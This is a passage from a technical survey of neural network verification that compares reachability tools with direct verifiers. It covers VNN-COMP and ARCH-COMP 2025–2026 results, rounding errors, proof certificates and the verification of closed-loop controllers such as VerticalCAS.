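| Problems solved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |

Each round took longer with refinement, up to 303 milliseconds instead of 119 on ACAS Xu, but the total time fell because there were fewer subproblems.

The shared coefficients also help CORA find counterexamples. It picks a point in the output zonotope that lies far inside the unsafe region, identifies the corresponding input, and runs the network on it. Within 50 rounds, this method found counterexamples for 647 sentence-classifier problems, compared with 257 for a standard gradient attack.

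A preimage is the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. CORA's refinement handles all input coordinates or constraints together, while other methods enclose preimages with linear bounds and solve a separate linear program for each coordinate or constraint.

### Listing the safe inputs

A verifier gives the same verdict of "unsafe" to a network that may fail only in a tiny region around the counterexample and to one that fails on half of its inputs. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues therefore try to find all the safe inputs. Finding them exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so their tool, ε-ProVe, approximates them by sampling.

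The method adds the specification to the network as a last layer whose single output is the safety level, then runs the network on random inputs from a box. If all sampled safety levels are nonnegative, it lists the box as safe, and if all are negative, as unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum side length ε.

Listing a box as safe thus relies only on testing samples from that box. Showing with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a single box is safe takes 1,379 samples. Marzari and colleagues calculate that about 3,250 samples per box are enough to keep this confidence for up to 10,000 boxes jointly, and they use 3,500.

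On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to list 335 boxes covering 78.5% of the input set. An exact count took almost four hours and found that 79.1% of the set was safe. On one ACAS Xu network, the tool found 2,462 boxes covering 97.5% of the inputs in 27 seconds. A million random samples gave an estimated safe share of 99.25% in 0.6 seconds but did not show where the safe inputs lie.

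Up to 0.5% of each listed box may still be unsafe, so engineers can use the list to find where to retrain a network but not to rule out an attack inside a box.

### What direct verification gives up

A direct verifier checks one specification. A proof that class 1 scores higher than class 2 gives no information about class 3 or about how high y₁ can rise. The size of the margin may also remain unclear, because the verifier stops once it has determined its sign. Clipping proved the example safe with a bound of 0.1 on the remaining inputs, although the true margin is 0.5.

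A new specification on the same inputs requires a new computation. The verifier can reuse the initial bounds on the hidden neurons, which don't depend on the specification, but not the splits and cuts that completed the earlier proof. Bounding every score separately, as localisation does, would cover more specifications.

An exact reachable set avoids this repetition only for specifications that share an input set. Of the ten original ACAS Xu properties, only the first two share one.

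## Reachability tools and direct verifiers on common benchmarks

Reachability tools do about as well as direct verifiers on small networks such as ACAS Xu, but do worse on large image networks. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition whose organisers run every tool on the same problems.

### The competition and its ranking

A competition instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves safety or finds a counterexample, and loses 150 for each wrong one. It loses no points for running out of time. On each benchmark, Ladner and colleagues rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100. Each team chooses from three rented machines of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with 64 processor cores but no GPU.

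The 2025 edition used the same scoring on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, as Kaulen and colleagues report. A benchmark is regular if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2026 there were 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 instances, and six extended ones. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The table shows their scores on the regular benchmarks, out of a possible 2,400 in 2026 and 1,600 in 2025:

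| Tool | Main approach | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Direct | 2,344.0 | 1,566.9 |
| Vibecheck | Mixed | 2,278.6 | – |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,813.6 | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | Direct | 1,725.5 | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 796.4 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 987.2 |
| Bright | Direct | 1,000.5 | – |
| n2v | Star sets and zonotopes | 984.5 | – |
| SuperSimple | Direct, without splitting | 665.3 | – |
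| ACT | Mixed | 650.3 | – |
| nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 450.8 | 593.3 |
| Agate | Intervals and input splitting | 0 | – |

Vibecheck combines zonotopes and star sets with adjustable linear bounds and branch-and-bound search. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### Small networks and image networks

The next table shows how many instances seven of the tools each solved on four benchmarks in 2026. A dash means the tool solved none or did not enter.

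| Tool | ACAS Xu (186) | CIFAR-100 (200) | TinyImageNet (200) | VGG16 (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 160 | 177 | 18 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 158 | 178 | 16 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 137 | 136 | 15 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 119 | 110 | 15 |
| NNV | 177 | 105 | 90 | – |
| CORA | 184 | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 183 | – | – | – |

On ACAS Xu, the two zonotope tools, PyRAT and CORA, solved slightly more instances than NeuralSAT and were faster. On the first 45 instances, all safe, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, CORA 2.1 to 7.8 and NeuralSAT 11.1 to 30.9.

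The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and thousands of inputs. On these benchmarks, NeuralSAT solved more instances than PyRAT, and CORA entered both but solved no instances. NNV's results are harder to interpret because one of its methods uses conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Small networks can also be difficult to verify. One benchmark, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor with a neural controller, has a network with only 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, proving 68 of them safe. PyRAT found eight counterexamples and NNV found nine, but neither proved any instance safe.

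### What the ranking leaves out

The total score favors tools that handle many kinds of networks. NNV ranks above CORA because it solved instances on 19 regular benchmarks and CORA on only 13, although CORA averaged 81 points on its 13 and NNV 61 on its 19. CORA's average overstates its performance because it leaves out the image benchmarks on which CORA solved nothing.

Penalties also affect the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier instances, but penalties for 86 rejected answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Without these and eight other penalties, its total score would have been about 1,866, ahead of PyRAT's.

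Teams used different hardware of equal cost. Most chose a GPU, while nnenum ran on 64 processor cores. NNV had a GPU but used it only for its conformal method. A difference in score may therefore reflect how well a program uses a GPU as well as how good its algorithm is. Speed within the time limit earns no extra points.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the comparison. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and for three of them it removed instances that a basic form of CROWN could verify. SuperSimple, which tries a gradient attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 regular instances, or 46%. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a malware-classification benchmark, and benchmarks like this do little to separate the more advanced tools.

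The tools also no longer divide cleanly into reachability tools and direct verifiers. NNV first searches for counterexamples and then tries increasingly precise star sets. PyRAT splits inputs or neurons, and CORA splits both and uses the specification to discard safe inputs. Their results therefore don't measure how well verification works when a tool only computes a reachable set and then checks it against the specification.

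### Changing only the use of the specification

A fairer test keeps the rest of the method fixed, as Koller and colleagues did when they switched CORA's specification-driven refinement on and off. Refinement more than halved the number of subproblems on both ACAS Xu and the sentence classifiers, but CORA solved more problems with it only on the sentence classifiers. CORA used refinement in the 2026 competition and still solved no CIFAR-100 instance, so the gap between CORA and α,β-CROWN must have other causes too.

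Anderson and Sojoudi's comparison of fitted sets is equally controlled, and there using the specification never gives a worse bound.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the specification to choose splits. When a bound fails, the method uses the point where the relaxed network violates the specification. In the three-neuron example from the previous section, the bound on y₁ − y₃ with slope 1 is lowest at x = (−1, 0), where it is −0.5 and the true margin is 2.5. The third neuron contributes 2 of the total error of 3, and the other two contribute 0.5 each. The third neuron is therefore a good choice to split, and splitting it completes the proof.

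On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this approach produced smaller search trees and took less time than established splitting rules. This comparison isolates the effect of using the specification less well than CORA's does, because ordinary branch and bound also uses the specification to decide which subproblems need splitting.

### Many specifications on the same inputs

A two-step verifier can store an enclosure and check it against many specifications. Suppose a digit classifier has seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, and a zonotope with p generators encloses the values at each layer. Mapping the zonotope from one hidden layer to the next takes 250 × 250 × p multiplications, or 375,000p for all six maps. Checking one linear inequality on the ten outputs takes about 10p.

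A direct verifier also needs little computation to repeat its first bound for another specification. Because CROWN can reuse its bounds on the 1,750 hidden neurons, comparing the correct class with nine rivals adds only nine backward calculations. The search that follows if these bounds fail takes much more computation. α,β-CROWN also adjusts the hidden-layer bounds to improve the final bound, so the adjusted bounds may suit one specification better than another.

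The ACAS Xu times from the NNV paper give a rough idea of when computing an exact reachable set saves time. Across all 45 networks, exact star sets took about 3.3 times as long as ReluVal for the third property. If ReluVal needed the same time for every new specification on those inputs, and checking the stored sets took no time, star sets would be faster from the fourth specification onwards. For the fourth property, star sets took about 17.4 times as long, so under the same assumptions they would be faster only from the eighteenth specification.

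These savings require a set precise enough to settle each specification. Refining a set for one specification, as CORA does, can remove outputs that matter for the next.

The competition doesn't measure reuse of results, because each tool starts again for every instance. Even if tools could keep their results between instances, reusing them would help with at most 45 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, since only the first two properties share an input set. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode as an idea for future editions.

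### The largest verified networks

VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 instances in 2026, when the time limit averaged 20 minutes per instance. Some instances allow changes to a single pixel, and others allow small changes to all 150,528 input values.

The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The benchmarks also include an image generator with 68 million parameters and a lattice network with 67 million, but only five inputs vary in the first and two in the second.

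Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow and replaced one type of normalisation with a simpler one. With each pixel value allowed to change by at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances within 100 seconds each.

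Training a network for verification helps, but the verifier can still run out of time. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest certified accuracy classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. On TinyImageNet, the best network reached only 41.9% accuracy and 28.4% certified accuracy.

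Current AI models are far larger. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many as VGG16 and 2.3 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion.

In the competition's sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies that vector. The verifier analyses only the small classifier, for every vector in a box around the variants of one sentence. It proves nothing about the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

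### When rounding changes the answer

Rounding can invalidate a proof in real arithmetic, as in the case of the network

f(x) = max(0, x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴

with x in [0.6, 1]. In exact arithmetic it returns x, so it satisfies the requirement f(x) ≥ 0.5. But 32-bit floating-point numbers between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ are two apart. The computer therefore rounds x + 2²⁴ down to 2²⁴ and returns 0 for every input, which violates the requirement.

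Rounding is also a problem for the competition, because a counterexample close to the edge of the safe set can be valid on one computer and invalid on another. Kaulen and colleagues found such cases in 2025 and scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance for counterexamples and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

The choice of whether to allow a tolerance made a large difference on CIFAR-100. NNV returned "safe" for 190 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the tools must have disagreed on at least 19 instances. Both still received full points under the official scoring without a tolerance. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong, and its score fell from 100 to 0. Rounding may not be the only reason for the disagreement. If NNV used its conformal method here, its guarantee covered random changes to the image and did not rule out rare counterexamples.

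SobolBox was affected even more. It samples outputs, refines the extremes by optimisation, and returns "safe" if the resulting range contains no unsafe output. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the sentence classifiers, 382 of its 795 accepted "safe" answers became errors once the organisers allowed the tolerance.

Under the stricter 2026 rules, one fixed version of ONNX Runtime recomputes the network's output for each counterexample. If the output misses the unsafe set by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the counterexample cannot overrule another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers. The new rule makes borderline decisions reproducible, but they are still not exact because ONNX Runtime also uses rounded arithmetic.

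Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT does so when running on a CPU, though its developers do not claim this for GPUs. Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for this purpose, from single activation functions to whole networks. The correct answers are known in advance, in some cases from testing every possible input.

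### Benchmarks with known answers

For most instances nobody knows the correct answer, so the organisers notice an incorrect "safe" result only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks make such errors easier to detect.

The first benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 logical formulas encoded as networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-hard. Half the formulas have a solution, so half the networks have a counterexample. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. CORA solved 99 and received one penalty.

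The second, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard gradient attacks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 instances, but CORA returned "safe" for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. The organisers counted all 30 "safe" answers as errors when they allowed the tolerance. In 2026, SuperSimple's gradient attack found no counterexamples on the 60 instances, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

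Other benchmarks offer little protection against false "safe" answers. In 2026, ACT returned "safe" for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false "safe" would be very hard to detect. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its vision-transformer answers may be correct, but the competition cannot confirm them. ACT still received 100 points for them, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark to 61.5.

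The published error counts combine false answers with missing or invalid counterexamples. A false proof is more serious than an invalid counterexample because it could lead someone to use an unsafe network, rather than waste an engineer's time. Agate has the most errors, 955, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on the sentence classifiers probably have a similar explanation. It found 573 valid counterexamples there, and adding 86 gives 659, close to the 662 that α,β-CROWN found. NeuralSAT also had no penalties on this benchmark in 2025, before the checks became stricter, and the reports list the same version of the tool for both years.

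### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can support an "unsafe" answer with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network, and a "safe" answer with a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

In the three-neuron example, class 1 fails to beat class 2 only if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. When the first two neurons are both active, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, so a counterexample would need

2x₁ ≥ 2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1.

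Doubling the second inequality and adding it to the first gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is impossible. The multipliers 1 and 2 are therefore a proof for this case. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system has no solution. A full proof gives multipliers for every case in the branch-and-bound search, and the checker confirms that the cases cover all inputs. The checker only multiplies and adds, so it can use exact fractions and avoid rounding errors.

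Because the checker could also contain faults, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one in Imandra, a programming language with a theorem prover, and proved the checker sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*).

Reachability tools may need additional proofs. CORA can replace a network with a smaller one whose outputs enclose those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) develops proofs for this method. These must show that the smaller network is safe and that this result carries over to the original. CORA's smaller networks also have a nonstandard structure, so proof checkers for ordinary networks may not accept them directly.

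Size also makes it harder to use a proof about a network inside a larger proof about a whole system. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network down in an interactive theorem prover may crash the prover, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. The prover would also need a precise definition of each type of operator the network uses, and PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, has more than 3,500 types.

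The competition does not yet require proofs of safety. In 2026 it accepted 1,982 "safe" answers from α,β-CROWN on the regular benchmarks without requiring proofs. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

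## Reachable sets over time when a network controls a system

When a network steers a vehicle or stabilises a machine, each output changes the state of the physical system, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Safety specifications for such a closed loop usually constrain the states, for example by requiring that a car never comes too close to the one ahead. They don't list the safe outputs at each moment, because whether an output is safe depends on the current state and on what the network does later.

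To analyse the network's tenth decision, a verifier must first compute which states the system can be in after the first nine.

If a formula gives the next state, the verifier can bound the controller and the motion together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) combines them into one computation graph, bounds its output, and repeats the calculation from the resulting set. Continuous motion usually has no exact formula for the next state, so the verifier must enclose the motion separately.

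### One control step

Many controllers read the state at regular intervals and hold their command constant in between. For a control period T, one step of the analysis goes as follows:

1. Start with a set Xₖ that contains every state the system can be in at time kT.
2. Enclose the network's outputs on Xₖ, using any enclosure for a single network. This gives the possible commands.
3. Enclose the system's motion under these commands. One set must contain all states during the period, and a smaller set must contain the states at its end.
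4. Check the set for the whole period against the specification. Use the set for the end of the period as Xₖ₊₁.

The set for the whole period matters because the system could pass through an unsafe state between two readings. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) computes both sets with validated simulation, a numerical method that bounds its own errors.

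### Keeping the link between state and command

Suppose a system moves at the commanded speed, so that ẋ = u. Its controller is the network

f(x) = max(0, −x) − max(0, x),

which equals −x. With a control period of half a second, the next state is x + 0.5 · (−x) = 0.5x, so the distance from zero halves at every step.

For states in [−1, 1], interval bounds give the exact range of commands, [−1, 1]. Adding half of this range to the states gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The enclosure grows even though the system moves towards zero, because the addition includes impossible combinations, such as state 1 with command 1.

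A zonotope keeps the command as a function of the state:

u = −x + ¼η₁ − ¼η₂, with η₁ and η₂ between −1 and 1.

The next state is then 0.5x + ⅛η₁ − ⅛η₂, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The table shows the largest distance from zero if the verifier repeats each calculation:

| Step | True states | Zonotope | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 57.7 |

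The zonotope's range of commands, [−1.5, 1.5], is wider than the exact range that intervals give, but it leads to a much better enclosure of the states. The tighter estimate of the network's outputs was also less useful in the example of the discs around the triangle.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model describes a set of motions by a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The model therefore preserves the relation between where a motion starts and where it goes.

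For the equation ẋ = −x, with a starting state x₀ in [−1, 1] and a time t of up to 0.1, a simple polynomial is x₀ − x₀t. To bound its error, the verifier guesses an interval, say [−0.01, 0.01], and inserts the polynomial plus this error into the integral form of the equation:

x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds.

The right side becomes x₀ − x₀t + ½x₀t², minus the integral of the guessed error. It differs from the polynomial by at most 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006. This fits inside the guess, which proves that the guess was large enough. If it had not fit, the verifier would have tried a larger guess. The verifier can repeat the calculation to narrow the interval. The true error is at most 0.0049.

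In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) combine Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds on the network. A linear Taylor model is equivalent to two parallel linear bounds, so they make CROWN use the same slope for its lower and upper bounds. The network's command is then a linear Taylor model in the same variables as the state, so the next step of the motion can be computed from both together. Some earlier tools converted the Taylor model to a box before analysing the network, which discards the relations between variables.

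Shen and Chou compared their tool, DiffReach, with immrax, which uses interval methods, on a quadrotor's equations of motion. DiffReach was slightly slower, but its enclosures were much tighter. The immrax enclosures became infinitely large in up to 95% of runs.

### How errors grow over many steps

The wrapping effect occurs over time as well as across layers, because each control step adds errors from approximating the network and the system's motion to the previous enclosure. A stabilising controller can counteract this by pulling nearby states together, but only if the enclosure retains enough information about how the command depends on the state.

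Shen and Chou measured the growth for a quadrotor with a neural controller by comparing the volume of the enclosure with the volume that sampled motions covered. The median ratio was 1.9 over the original time span and 18.6 over a span five times as long. Splitting the ranges of the quadrotor's three orientation angles reduced the ratio for the longer span to 6.2. These medians leave out failed runs, in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting lowered the share of failed runs from 42% to 24%.

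Large initial sets cause similar problems. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) tested five methods on a pendulum with a neural controller. All five produced usable enclosures when the starting angle varied by 0.2 radians. When it varied by 1 radian, only the hybrid zonotopes did, and they took 40 minutes. The other tools used settings chosen for the small set, although the paper reports finding no better ones. One of them, NNV, also succeeded after the initial set was split into 160 parts.

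Bounding several steps together avoids some of the error, because the verifier doesn't have to simplify the set after each one. In a test over ten discrete steps, Shen and Chou found that applying CROWN to all steps jointly gave slightly tighter enclosures than their step-by-step method, which was about 100 times faster, partly because of its implementation.

### VerticalCAS: a classifier inside the loop

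Some controllers choose from a short list of commands, so the classification boundary affects how the system moves. One example is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The VerticalCAS benchmark builds on *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019).

The system has nine possible advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Like ACAS Xu, it uses networks to save storage. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), a slightly larger version reduced 1.22 gigabytes of tables to 103 kilobytes and gave the same advisory as the tables 94.9% of the time.

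*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark version. Every second, the current network receives the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. The highest-scoring advisory determines which accelerations the pilot may choose and which network is used in the next second.

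The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses.

At each step, CROWN-Reach, a tool that combines CROWN with Taylor models, checks that the advisory is the same for every state in the set. As with an image classifier, a positive margin over every alternative is enough to show this. If the advisory is the same and the acceleration is fixed, the network adds no error to the motion. All altitudes in the set then shift by the same amount, so the set remains four feet wide.

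Most tools can't follow all of the pilot's choices efficiently, so the competition lets them fix one rule. The pilot either always takes the middle acceleration or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach reached the same verdicts:

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Safe | Safe |
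| 22.5 feet per second | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 feet per second | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 feet per second | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The failures at the two highest rates don't reveal a fault in the networks. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. At that acceleration, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second still loses 29.5 feet in two seconds, leaving a gap of 99.5 feet. No sequence of advisories could meet the specification from that state, or from any of the starting altitudes at 28.5 feet per second.

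The "safe" verdict in the worst-acceleration column also doesn't necessarily cover all of the pilot's choices. The rule picks the most dangerous acceleration for the next second, but another choice might lead to a worse advisory later.

### When more than one advisory is possible

If the set of states crosses a classification boundary, the verifier has to follow every advisory that the network might give. Suppose a controller adds 2 to a state x if x ≥ 0 and subtracts 2 otherwise. For x in [−1, 1], there are three ways to continue:

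- **Enclose the commands in one interval.** The commands lie in [−2, 2], so the next states lie in [−3, 3]. This includes the effect of commands such as 0, which the controller never gives.
- **Follow each command from the whole set.** The next states lie in [−3, −1] or [1, 3].
- **Cut the set at the boundary first.** The next states lie in [−3, −2] or [2, 3].

Following each command separately is enough to prove that the system stays at least 0.5 away from zero after the step. Only cutting the set proves that it stays at least 1.5 away.

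Clavière and colleagues apply each possible command to the whole set of states. They store every box of states with its command, because the command also selects the next network. With the five advisories of ACAS Xu, one box could become 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, after 20 steps. To prevent this, they merge the closest boxes that share a command until only five remain. Merging saves time but adds error, because the merged boxes cover more states than the originals.

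They tested the method on encounters at equal altitude and fixed speeds. They divided the intruder's possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells and split difficult cells up to twice. After about 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states, but only about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The analysis did not determine whether the remaining states were safe or unsafe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) later applied backward reachability to the same kind of closed loop and concluded that the network compression was unsafe.

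Julian and Kochenderfer divide the whole state space into cells and use a verifier to find every action the network could output in each one. They then compute the next states each action could lead to and mark every cell that contains any of them. On a standard control problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, they used 341,523 cells. The verifier ReluVal found a total of 344,127 possible actions across the cells in 73 seconds, so fewer than 1% of the cells had more than one possible action.

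Testing 100 random points in each cell missed one of these actions. Missing even one can make a closed-loop proof unsound, because the verifier then leaves out the states that action could lead to.

A hybrid zonotope can represent several advisories and accelerations in one set because its binary coefficients can stand for choices. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* first showed that only four of the nine VerticalCAS advisories could occur in the region of interest. It then computed reachable sets for all the pilot's choices and found a violation in 0.8 seconds, after 2.8 seconds of preparation.

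The benchmark's units complicate this analysis. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) gives the advised climb and descent rates in feet per minute, while Sasaki and colleagues give them in feet per second. The hybrid-zonotope analysis compares the value 1,500 with climb rates of at most 100, so it never treats an aircraft as having reached the advised rate. This comparison doesn't affect the violation, which is unavoidable at the highest descent rates, but it could affect proofs of safety.

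### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP's category for neural controllers complements VNN-COMP, which tests networks on their own. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in 2026. They ran on the same hardware, but not every tool attempted all 12 benchmarks. The organisers don't rank the tools.

The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows selected results for the three tools that analysed sampled control:

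| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

No tool was best in every case. The quadrotor has 12 state variables and must reach a given altitude range and stay there. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 parts and took about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the property only when the initial ranges of position and velocity were 100 times narrower.

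On the docking benchmark, the simulated spacecraft appeared stable, but CORA's enclosure kept growing, and CORA had reached no verdict after 95 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The margin is also very small, with a fastest starting speed of 0.396 and a limit of 0.403 at the nearest starting position, so a slight overestimate can make the check fail. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

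In the cart-pole benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and each of these 500 control steps can add error. CORA verified the benchmark only after cutting each of the four initial ranges to 40% of its width, so the proof covers 2.6% of the original set by volume.

These results have changed little since 2025. JuliaReach became faster on several benchmarks, but the tools settled essentially the same instances as the year before.

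### Sampled and continuous control

immrax doesn't support commands that stay constant between readings. It assumes that the network responds continuously to the state, which makes it a different system. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the angle stays in the required range from 0.5 seconds onwards. immrax found a motion that hadn't entered the range by then. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already noted a disagreement on this benchmark.

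Both verdicts can be correct. In the earlier example with ẋ = u and the command −x, a state that starts at 1 reaches 0.5 after half a second if the controller holds its command. If the controller responds continuously, the state falls only to e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The sampled controller therefore meets a requirement to be below 0.55 by that time, while the continuous one doesn't. A proof for continuous control doesn't apply to a sampled controller without a further argument.

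### Training controllers for verification

How a controller was trained can matter as much as the choice of verifier. In the competition's navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The benchmark includes two controllers of the same size, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states and the other on whole sets of states to account for uncertainty about the robot's state.

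| Tool | Robustly trained controller | Standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2.3 s | 412 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 s | 135 s |
| JuliaReach | 7.6 s | Not verified |
| immrax, continuous control | 33 s | No result |

CORA had to split the initial set repeatedly for the standard controller, which took about 180 times as long as the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. The task and network size were the same, so the difference comes from the trained weights. Both controllers meet the specification, so testing them for violations would not have revealed this difference.

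Shen and Chou build verification into training more directly by penalizing the total width of the reachable sets, which DiffReach can differentiate with respect to the network's weights. Training starts with short time spans and gradually lengthens them, because early in training the network can produce enclosures too large to learn from.

This gave much tighter reachable sets on a quadrotor and on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object, with only slightly worse prediction or tracking. However, when the controller's model of the system is a learned network, the guarantee applies to that model, and engineers also need a bound on the model's error to extend the guarantee to the real system.
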